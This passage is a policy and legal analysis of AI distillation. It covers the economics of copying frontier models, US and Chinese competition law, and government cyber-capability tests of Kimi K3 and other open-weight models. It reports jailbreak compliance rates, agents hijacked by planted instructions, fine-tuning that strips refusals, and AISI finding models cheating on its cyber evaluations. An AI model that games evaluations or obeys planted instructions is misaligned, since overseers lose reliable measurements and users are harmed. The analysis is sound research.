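Most complaints about commercial harm rest on the incentive to invest. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from work that others paid for, and the argument has four steps:

1. Developing a frontier model is very expensive.
2. Making a distilled copy costs far less.
3. The copy takes customers from the original or forces its price down.
4. Developers therefore invest less than would be best for society.

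Guan's *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation* illustrates the difference in cost by comparing DeepSeek's $6 million training bill with the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI put at far more than $100 million. Guan acknowledges that $6 million probably isn't DeepSeek's full cost.

The price of the copied answers is a better measure of what a copier pays for the teacher's help. Anthropic has charged $15 per million tokens for answers from its mid-sized Sonnet models. At that price, the estimated 288 billion tokens that Alibaba collected would cost about $4.3 million, a trivial sum next to the cost of a frontier model. But Alibaba would still have to pay to pretrain its own model, as would anyone building a model the size of Kimi K3. Step 2 is therefore much more convincing for a small student fine-tuned on a rival's answers than for a large model that used those answers at one stage of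 its training.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer spends $2 billion on a model that will sell for 18 months before a better one replaces it. Customers pay $250 million a month and cost $100 million a month to serve, which leaves a surplus of $150 million. After t months a copy appears and takes a share s of the customers for the remaining time. In millions of dollars, the developer's profit is:

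profit = 150 × [t + (18 − t)(1 − s)] − 2,000

| What happens | Surplus over 18 months | Profit after development cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rival appears | $2,700 million | $700 million |
| A copy takes 30% of customers after 6 months | $2,160 million | $160 million |
| A copy takes 50% after 6 months | $1,800 million | −$200 million |
| A copy takes 50% after 12 months | $2,250 million | $250 million |
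| The developer keeps every customer but cuts prices by 20% after 6 months | $2,100 million | $100 million |
| An independent rival takes 30% after 9 months | $2,295 million | $295 million |

A copy that arrives after six months has to take about 39% of the customers before the developer loses money, rising to 78% if it arrives after a year. A price cut reduces the developer's surplus by a larger percentage than it reduces the price, because the cost of serving customers stays the same. A 20% cut lowers the monthly surplus from $150 million to $100 million, the same reduction as losing a third of the customers.

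The most important assumption is what would have happened without the copying. Suppose the company behind the copy would have independently built an equally good model three months later and taken the same 30%. The original developer would then have made $295 million in profit instead of $160 million, so copying cost it $135 million. If the developer instead assumed it would have had no rivals, it would claim $540 million. The evidence favours the smaller figure, because it suggests that distillation saved Chinese developers some months rather than giving them models they could never have built.

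A loss to the developer is also not enough to establish step 4. The developer in the example loses $600 million by cutting its prices, but its customers save the same amount. Society is worse off only if the developer fails to build a later model that would have been worth more than it cost. Companies can also invest too much. If two companies each spend an extra $1 billion to release similar models a month earlier, much of their reward comes from taking each other's customers.

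Some theory supports the link between competition and investment. *Power Couple?* (2026), which is mainly about AI and renewable energy, models two developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition can reduce the extra revenue they earn from greater capability, which gives them less reason to expand. But any good rival could have this effect, whether or not it copied anything.

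### Prices, usage and investment since 2025

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens for R1's output in January 2025, when OpenAI was charging $60 for its comparable o1 model. That June, OpenAI cut the price of a newer reasoning model, o3, by 80%. More efficient software and competition from Google may explain much of the cut, so it isn't clear how much R1 contributed to it, and even less clear how much anything R1 had learned from OpenAI did. Chinese models were still competing on price in July 2026. Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that American companies should "absolutely" use the ones that were better value. Huang had a financial interest in their use, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run them.

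Estimates of how much people use these models vary widely. Fedasiuk writes that China's open models handle "the majority of global AI workloads", but links to an article on an AI-tools site with 60% in its headline. Figures that high usually describe traffic on a marketplace rather than all use. OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one API, reported with the investment firm a16z that open-weight models handled about a third of its tokens by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% over the year. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, so its figures probably overstate open-weight models' share of the whole market. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put open-weight models at 11% of business use in December 2025, down from 19% a year earlier.

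Consumers seem to have switched even less. In an August 2025 lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, xAI (2025) alleged that OpenAI controlled at least 80% of the chatbot market. As a rival trying to prove a monopoly, xAI had an incentive to choose a high number, but even a much lower share would leave little room for copies.

A share of tokens also overstates the share of revenue lost. At January 2025 prices, a customer who moved from o1 to R1 would have paid about 4% as much for the same amount of output, and might have used far more because it was cheap. Some of that use would never have gone to OpenAI.

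The work of switching models helps protect the original developer from losing customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a business that adapts an established developer's model for its users. As the business learns how to get good results from that model, it has more reason to stay when a competitor arrives. A distilled copy might weaken this protection, because a model that behaves like Claude should respond well to prompts that people wrote for Claude. If so, a copy would take more customers than an equally capable model that behaves differently.

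Investors have kept funding Anthropic at rising valuations despite the threat of copying. It raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025, weeks after R1 had alarmed the stock market. In February 2026, the month it published its accusations, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. This is good evidence that copying on its present scale will not stop frontier development, but weaker evidence that copying does no harm. Investors might have paid even more without the copying, or might expect the government to restrict it.

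### Who benefits from the copies

Businesses that use the cheaper models gain directly. China's Ministry of Commerce pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. The ministry is an interested party, but the start-ups made that appeal on their own behalf. Fedasiuk also warns that a general ban on distillation would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" from everyone else. Neither argument resolves the concern about future models, because the start-ups' savings don't fund the training of new ones.

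The developers have also benefited from other people's work. Sokhansanj lists open-source software, published research, human writing in general and user data. On this view, new rights against distillation would let frontier developers learn from everyone while preventing others from learning from them, and would concentrate the industry further.

That is a strong answer to the claim that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves everything its model earns, but a weaker answer to the incentive argument, which doesn't depend on who deserves what. A company that learned from a million websites could still cut its spending if it expected others to copy its model. But anyone who accepts the incentive argument for AI developers should also apply it to the newspapers and novelists whose work those developers trained on. They also pay to produce text, and may produce less if AI companies sell a substitute.

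### Terms that forbid competing models

The developers' terms of use might themselves harm competition. Even a company that dominates its market may usually refuse to deal with a rival. A court rejected hiQ's claims that antitrust law required LinkedIn to let it collect profiles, and Henderson and Lemley expect similar claims against AI developers to fail. They think challenges to the conditions a developer imposes are more promising, because courts are more suspicious of a company that sells only to customers who agree not to compete with it.

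In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), customers alleged that LinkedIn had given better access to its APIs to companies that signed agreements not to compete with it. The judge refused to dismiss the case. If a court took the same view of AI terms, a customer would still need to show that the developer had market power and that the restriction made buyers worse off. xAI's figure of 80% would help show that OpenAI has market power in chatbots, but it is weak evidence of market power in APIs, where Anthropic, Google and others sell similar services.

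Terms that prohibit competitive distillation could hinder newcomers more if all the leading developers adopt them than if only OpenAI does. Law.asia's *OpenAI v DeepSeek中的AI模型蒸馏技术争议* (2025), a column by two Chinese lawyers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the companies with such terms. But companies don't break antitrust law just by adopting similar terms independently, and American courts have long accepted preventing free riding as a legitimate reason for some restrictions. The dispute would then depend on how much copying deters investment.

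Henderson and Lemley also discuss copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control more than it covers. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court refused to enforce the copyright in a program because its licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. This defence does little to help a distiller, because Anthropic probably has no copyright in Claude's answers and would sue for breach of contract instead.

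The objection is more persuasive against a broad ban than a narrow one. A customer who promises not to train on Claude's answers can still build a rival model in other ways. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, Anthropic used its broader ban on competing products to cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools. Using Claude to write ordinary software is very different from training on its answers, even if the software belongs to a rival.

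A broad ban can also catch customers who weren't competitors when they signed up. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes Anthropic's move into legal and financial software, where some of its customers sell products built on general-purpose models. A company that has used Claude for years to build a contract-review service could be in breach because Anthropic has launched one too. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, considers antitrust principles "potentially decisive" for distillation but still undeveloped. A suit by one of these customers would test those principles better than a suit by a company that had used thousands of false accounts.

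### Free riding in American law

American law once treated free riding as a wrong even when the material had no copyright. During the First World War, the International News Service (INS) took Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers on the East Coast and wired them to its customers, including papers further west. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court ruled against INS for trying "to reap where it has not sown". Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge should be free for everyone to use once someone has voluntarily shared it.

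Later courts moved much closer to Brandeis. In 1929 Judge Learned Hand refused to extend the ruling to copied silk patterns and treated it as limited to its own facts. In 1938 the Supreme Court abolished the general federal common law on which it rested, which left the matter to the states. The Copyright Act of 1976 then displaced most state claims of this type. In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the federal appeals court in New York held that a claim could survive for "hot news" if five conditions were met:

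- the claimant gathers or produces the information at a cost
- the information is time-sensitive
- the defendant is free riding on the claimant's efforts
- the two compete directly
- free riding would threaten the existence or quality of the claimant's product

The NBA lost its case against Motorola, which was sending basketball scores to pagers. Motorola paid people to follow the games and report the scores, so it wasn't free riding on any similar service from the league.

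A claim by Anthropic or OpenAI would meet the first condition and perhaps the fourth, wherever the copy and the original compete for the same customers. It would probably fail on time-sensitivity, because working code or a solution to a physics problem is as useful next year as it is today. Anthropic could argue that its lead over rivals lasts only a few months, but that lead isn't the information the copier took. The condition about threatening the product would make the record of investment relevant, and that record so far favours the copier.

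California courts have described misappropriation more broadly, without requiring hot news. A misappropriation claim there would face Henderson and Lemley's preemption argument and be more vulnerable to it than a claim for breach of terms, because it could be brought against people who never agreed to those terms.

### The Douyin ruling

Chinese law gives more protection here. Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires businesses to act fairly and in good faith and to follow business ethics, and courts use it against conduct that no specific rule covers. Under a 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, judges consider industry practice, the company's intentions, and the effect on consumers, competition and the public interest (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *新《反不正当竞争法司法解释》亮点快评*).

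In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, introduced an effect that turned people's faces into manga characters in live video. Douyin's owner, ByteDance, had trained the model behind the effect on pictures drawn by artists. Seven weeks later another company, Yiruike, launched a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling in Douyin's favour, protecting the model's structure and parameters (its weights) under Article 2 rather than copyright law. China IP Law Update, in *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), believes this was the first Chinese case of its kind. According to its *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court reasoned that Douyin had a competitive interest worth protecting because it had invested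 heavily in a model that brought it users and income. The court found that Yiruike had probably used the model directly, since it had been able to obtain it, the structure and layer data closely matched, and Yiruike offered no adequate evidence of independent development. The court also found that Yiruike had thereby saved the cost of drawings and training, broken the accepted ethics of the AI industry and drawn away Douyin's users with a close substitute.

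The decision essentially turns the free-riding argument into a legal rule. The Supreme People's Court later chose it as a "typical case", which guides other courts but doesn't bind them.

### Whether the ruling reaches distillation

*Douyin* would fit stolen weights (case 1) very well. Distillation is harder, because the student has its own weights and often a different structure. A distillation case would lack both the direct use that the court condemned and the matching files that proved it. A Chinese court that followed the decision closely would probably not extend it to distillation.

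The same court could take a broader view, because its reasons for calling the conduct unfair also apply to many distilled copies. Chinese courts have used similar reasons against companies that took published data rather than a model. IP Helpdesk's *Evolving China's judicial practice* (2025) describes a case in which a company took data from an e-commerce platform. The court held that the platform had rights in the collection because it had invested in it, and that the company had raised the platform's costs and diverted its customers. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, warn AI companies that mass scraping for training data can be unfair if the result substitutes for the original service or free-rides on its data.

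The two lawyers writing for Law.asia reach a different conclusion about distillation itself. They consider the method of access decisive, and think it is hard to accuse a developer of unfair competition if it only collects answers through a public API, without taking parameters or source code. They also think a dominant company that banned all distillation might be abusing its position. Their analysis is reasonable for case 4, but it doesn't consider the thousands of false accounts in case 3.

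A 2025 revision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law may help the developer. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) calls the revision's lack of guidance on distillation regrettable. But since October 15, 2025, the law has prohibited using fraud, or getting around technical controls, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Using false accounts looks like fraud, but it is harder to say whether Anthropic "holds" an answer that Claude writes only when somebody asks for it.

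If the claim depended on Article 2, both sides could cite evidence about business ethics. According to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, ByteDance banned GPT-generated material from its models' training data in 2023 and tested its models for similarity to GPT. This suggests that at least one major Chinese developer thought training on such material was improper or legally risky. An accused company could cite Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil each other's models. But that testimony doesn't excuse using false identities, and Chinese judges can consider a company's intentions as well as common practice.

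Some Chinese scholars think courts already use Article 2 too freely. Liu (2025), in *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度*, argues that judges should require substantial substitution in the claimant's main market and leave competitors free to use the claimant's work in secondary markets. That test would be hard for Anthropic to meet in China, where it doesn't sell Claude and so loses no customers to a Chinese copy. Anthropic could point to sales lost elsewhere, but it would then be asking a Chinese court to protect its position in foreign markets.

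Chinese developers might benefit more from the law than American ones. The revised statute also covers conduct abroad, and Mondaq's *China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law Enters Full Implementation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Chinese market regulator set out plans to enforce it against foreign acts that disrupt China's market or harm rights there. If an American company distilled a closed Chinese model and its copy took customers in China, the Chinese developer could bring the complaint that Anthropic now makes, and would have a stronger claim than Anthropic's to have lost sales in China.

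## Dangerous capabilities in open-weight copies

When a law firm leaves Claude for a cheaper copy, Anthropic loses money but nobody else is harmed. The security complaint is that copies could help people who intend harm, such as a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network and avoid a company that filters requests and checks accounts. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) linked the commercial and security complaints in a joint report on Chinese AI models. It found that much of the models' apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable.

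In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that most AI safety policy assumes a few companies run the powerful models and can intervene with filters or identity checks. Clark thinks an open release of a model as strong as Kimi K3 ends that control. Anthropic would gain commercially if others shared this worry, but Clark also expects open models to bring a boom in entrepreneurship.

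The argument that copying endangers the public has four premises:

1. Distillation passes on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, along with the useful ones.
2. It does not pass on the teacher's safeguards.
3. Once a developer releases the student's weights, anyone can remove whatever safeguards the student has, and nobody can recall it.
4. The copy gives people uplift beyond what other open models already give them. Uplift means how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than with what was already available.

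The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If hacking skill doesn't pass from the teacher model to the student model, the danger comes from the student's developer and would exist without any copying. If other open models are just as useful to a criminal, the copy hasn't made anyone less safe.

### Hacking tests of Kimi K3

The most detailed public evidence is about hacking. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in the days between its launch as an online service and the release of its weights. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

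One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. It then has to build the most powerful exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) it can. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes 16 milestones for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches, so a score of 32% doesn't mean that 32% of the attacks succeeded.

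The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table also shows Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which was the best open-weight model at hacking until K3 appeared.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
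| Flaws exploited to the point of running any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The second row matters most to a victim, because an exploit that runs the attacker's code can take over the computer, while one that only crashes the browser is a nuisance. K3 never produced an exploit that ran the attacker's code for any of the 41 flaws. If those flaws are typical, a model that could do so even 7% of the time would probably have succeeded at least once.

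K3 did better on the network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had directed it to and given it initial access. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real network because nobody defends it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately left a way through. Two days earlier, AISI had reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could distort some scores.

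K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models, however, were tested with their system-level safeguards (the filters and similar checks that run around a model) switched off, to measure the most that each model could do. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the 76.2% measures the models' ability, not how much help a criminal with an ordinary account could have got from them in July.

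Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers also didn't name the American models. CAISI had named some two weeks earlier in its report on GLM-5.2. In that report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the later report, so differences of a few points don't mean much. But K3 seems to have been well behind the newest American models and only slightly behind two others that anyone could buy.

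### Whether the skill came from the teacher

These scores don't show where K3 learned to hack. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training open models on a safeguarded frontier model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model. So distillation can pass on a dangerous capability even when the teacher has good safeguards. But the size of the effect in chemistry is a poor guide to the effect in hacking, and it is not evidence of what Moonshot or Z.AI did.

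K3 did very well on general coding tests and much worse at building exploits, which could even suggest that the American safeguards worked. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the gap. The filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming and very few attacks, and a student model trained on it would learn to program but not to hack. If that is right, copying Claude is a poor way to get its most dangerous skills, and the first premise is weak for the skills that worry officials most.

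GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation very well. Its developer, Z.AI, is one of the firms that US agencies accuse of distilling on the largest scale. If the teachers' filters had kept hacking skill out of the copied data, GLM-5.2 should have lagged further behind in hacking than in everything else. But CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. It was also significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI had built.

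K3's weakness may also have simpler explanations. Moonshot may not have put much effort into hacking at that stage. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the popular benchmarks at some cost to its broader ability. If so, its hacking scores would look low only in comparison with inflated coding scores.

Moonshot's next model makes it look more likely that hacking skill depends on the developer's own training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on October 23, is K3 with much more training. Moonshot ran both models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks while K3.1 Pro solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot hasn't said how much of the extra training used text from other companies' models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, which is very good at hacking, so it would have been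 hard for Moonshot to collect many of Mythos's answers.

Copied answers could still have helped indirectly. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, and no filter can block ordinary debugging without making the model useless to programmers. A student model that learned from Claude how to work through a large body of code would probably learn more easily when its developer taught it about exploits, but nobody has published a measurement of this effect for any of the Chinese models.

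### Refusals, filters and account checks

Whether safeguards pass to a student model depends on the kind of safeguard. Filters and account checks run on the American developer's servers, so copying a model's answers doesn't copy them. The second premise is certainly true of these safeguards, but it is also true of models that weren't trained on another model's outputs. Moonshot would have had to build its own filters for K3 even if it had never sent Claude a request.

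Developers train refusals into the model itself, so a student trained on conversations in which Claude declines to write malware will learn to decline as well. Copiers probably delete most of these conversations, since they are paying for useful answers. The student's refusals then depend mainly on its own developer's safety training.

CAISI has tested several Chinese models, including three from DeepSeek in September 2025: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

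Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. This danger differs from the one in the four-premise argument, which concerns uplift to a user who wants to do harm. A hijacked agent harms its own user, for instance by sending their passwords to a thief.

GLM-5.2 did considerably better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, although each task could run to 300 messages. It seems to have learned to react to malicious wording more than to the activity itself.

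GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong answers would therefore appear dangerous on this test, even though it would be of little use to a terrorist.

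CAISI left the American models' filters on when it tested safeguards, although they were off when it measured ability. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no filters. These tests fairly reflect what users of each model would encounter, but some of the difference in results is due to filters that any downloaded model would lack, including an American one.

### Poor safeguards without copying

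Even very weak safeguards are little evidence that a model was distilled. A model that has only been through pretraining does not refuse requests reliably, because it has learned to continue any text, including a recipe for a bomb. The developer adds refusals in later training, which costs money and annoys customers when the model refuses something harmless. A company in a hurry may do very little of this training. If DeepSeek had written all of its training data itself and then skipped most of the safety training, R1-0528 might have failed the jailbreak test just as badly.

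The results from Chinese models don't suggest that copying makes a model refuse less. The US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.AI of distilling American models, yet Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused far more than the DeepSeek models of a year earlier. Z.AI presumably cared more about refusals or had more time to work on them.

Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not push the limits of what open models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts, which solved 90.5% of Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 81% for the released version. These figures come from Moonshot and are favorable to it, but the comparison can identify the effect of the cuts because the two versions should differ only in the material removed. The cuts reduced the score by 9.5 points, while the rest of the new training had raised it by far more.

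A similar experiment could isolate the effect of distillation. A developer would take one pretrained model and make four versions of it, with or without copied answers and with or without safety training. The versions without copied answers would need the same number of examples from somewhere else, or the experiment would only show that more training helps. The testers would then measure two things. One is how well each version hacks after they have removed its refusals, and the other is how often it refuses as released. The numbers here are invented:

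| Version | Hacking tasks solved, refusals removed | Malicious requests refused as released |
|---|---|---|
| A. Own examples, no safety training | 24% | 5% |
| B. Copied answers, no safety training | 30% | 12% |
| C. Own examples, safety training | 24% | 85% |
| D. Copied answers, safety training | 30% | 86% |

In this example, copying adds 6 points of hacking ability and slightly increases refusals, because a few of the teacher's refusals ended up in the training data. Safety training accounts for nearly all the remaining differences. Someone who saw only B and C would notice that the copied model was more dangerous and much less safe, and might blame copying for both. People mostly make this mistake in public debate, because they compare Chinese models accused of distillation that have had little safety training with American models that have had a lot.

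Nobody has published such an experiment on a model of K3's size. Moonshot could run it but has no reason to publish the result. An American developer could run it without anyone's permission, using an open model as the student and its own model as the teacher.

### Removal and recall

In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost nothing, even though OpenAI had given it extensive safety training. It did about as well as before on a general science test. CAISI likewise treats its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, since someone who has the weights doesn't have to rely on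 clever prompts.

An attacker often has no safeguards to remove. AISI says its tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks but usually complied when AISI tried again. When AISI tested K3.1 Pro in December 2026, the model refused none of its hacking tasks.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might last longer, since a user can't bring out a skill that the model never learned, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining and found that the model was about as good at biology as expected without the cut. AISI found in October 2026 that filtering worked well in open-weight models of proteins but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks after the cuts.

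"Anyone" in the third premise is a slight exaggeration. Even compressed to half a byte each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights require the memory of at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, so the model can't run on a gaming computer. But people without that hardware can rent access. Willison (2026) noted on July 27, the day Moonshot released the weights, that the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering K3 from seven providers. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

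These hosting companies could filter requests and close accounts, which would preserve some of the control that Clark thinks an open release destroys. These safeguards only work against people who need a host. A criminal group or an intelligence service that can rent or buy the chips can run the model itself, without anyone else seeing its requests.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic can quickly change Claude's filters if it learns that criminals have found a way around them, and it can withdraw the model if necessary. Moonshot can stop hosting K3, but it can't delete other people's copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous capabilities.

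The third premise is therefore largely right, but it concerns open weights rather than distillation. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, just as Moonshot cannot recall K3. A company that distilled Claude but kept the student model closed could filter its inputs and outputs and withdraw it at any time. Anyone who mainly fears irreversible release should worry about every very capable open model, whether or not it was distilled.

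Such a person would also have to weigh the benefits. AISI points out that people can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks and use them for safety research that needs the weights. Open models can also help with defence. In July 2026 OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself.

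### Uplift over other open models

Suppose a gang without AI breaks into 5% of the companies it targets. With the best open model available it breaks into 12%, and with a new one, 15%. The new model's uplift is 3 percentage points, because the gang could already get the first 7 from the older model. Tests of a model by itself measure this uplift only indirectly. A direct measurement would compare people using the new model with people using the older one, and none of the government tests did this.

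OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss was an early attempt to apply the idea. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and more than a million dollars to spend. They compared the resulting model with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

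The altered gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for "high" risk. In general, gpt-oss was slightly better at biology than the Chinese models. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it beat R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and published the weights.

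OpenAI had an interest in this answer because it wanted to release the model. But it had not given the Chinese models the same harmful training, which would probably have made them more capable, so the true difference may have been even smaller. The study is also out of date, because open models have since become far better at hacking than any it examined.

US agencies have since said that DeepSeek distilled American models for R1 and that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for K2. If so, OpenAI judged its own release safe partly because copies of its own models had already made much of the same ability available. Every later comparison has the same problem. Comparing a new model with existing ones is still the right way to decide whether to release one more, but it doesn't show how much harm copying has done, because the baseline already includes the effect of earlier copying. A long series of releases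 could also add a great deal in total even if each added only 2 or 3 points.

A better baseline would be an open model that nobody accuses of unauthorised distillation, and gpt-oss can serve for late 2025. CAISI tested it on two hacking benchmarks alongside Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November, three months after gpt-oss. CVE-Bench tests models on known flaws in web applications, and Cybench sets exercises where the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text.

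| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

K2 Thinking scored higher on one test and gpt-oss on the other, with almost identical averages. The DeepSeek models scored lower than gpt-oss on both. So at the end of 2025, the accused Chinese models gave hackers little or nothing that OpenAI hadn't already released for free.

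That was no longer true by the summer of 2026. K3 clearly beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, and reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 therefore gave some uplift over other open models. But the developers of all the leading open models are now among the firms accused of distillation, so comparing K3 with GLM-5.2 shows what one accused company added to the work of another. It does not show what either would have achieved without the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, so there is no obvious American baseline either.

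### The lag behind closed models

AISI instead measures how many months open models trail closed ones. It finds the closed model whose results are closest to those of a new open model and counts the months between their releases. Its July 2026 estimate used 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse than Opus 4.5 on the network.

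AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its tools to them.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Those extra attempts may help an attacker more than a few extra points on a benchmark would, although they don't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

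In December 2026 AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach this level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, though OpenAI's two newest models had already done so.

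With so few attempts, three successes out of ten and two out of ten are effectively the same result. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 again ran with its safeguards off, while K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it to customers. The two models were about equally good at hacking, but only K3.1 Pro would have helped an ordinary customer do it. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed attempts, and those cost the same, each success on the first network cost about $140, which is still very little for breaking into a company.

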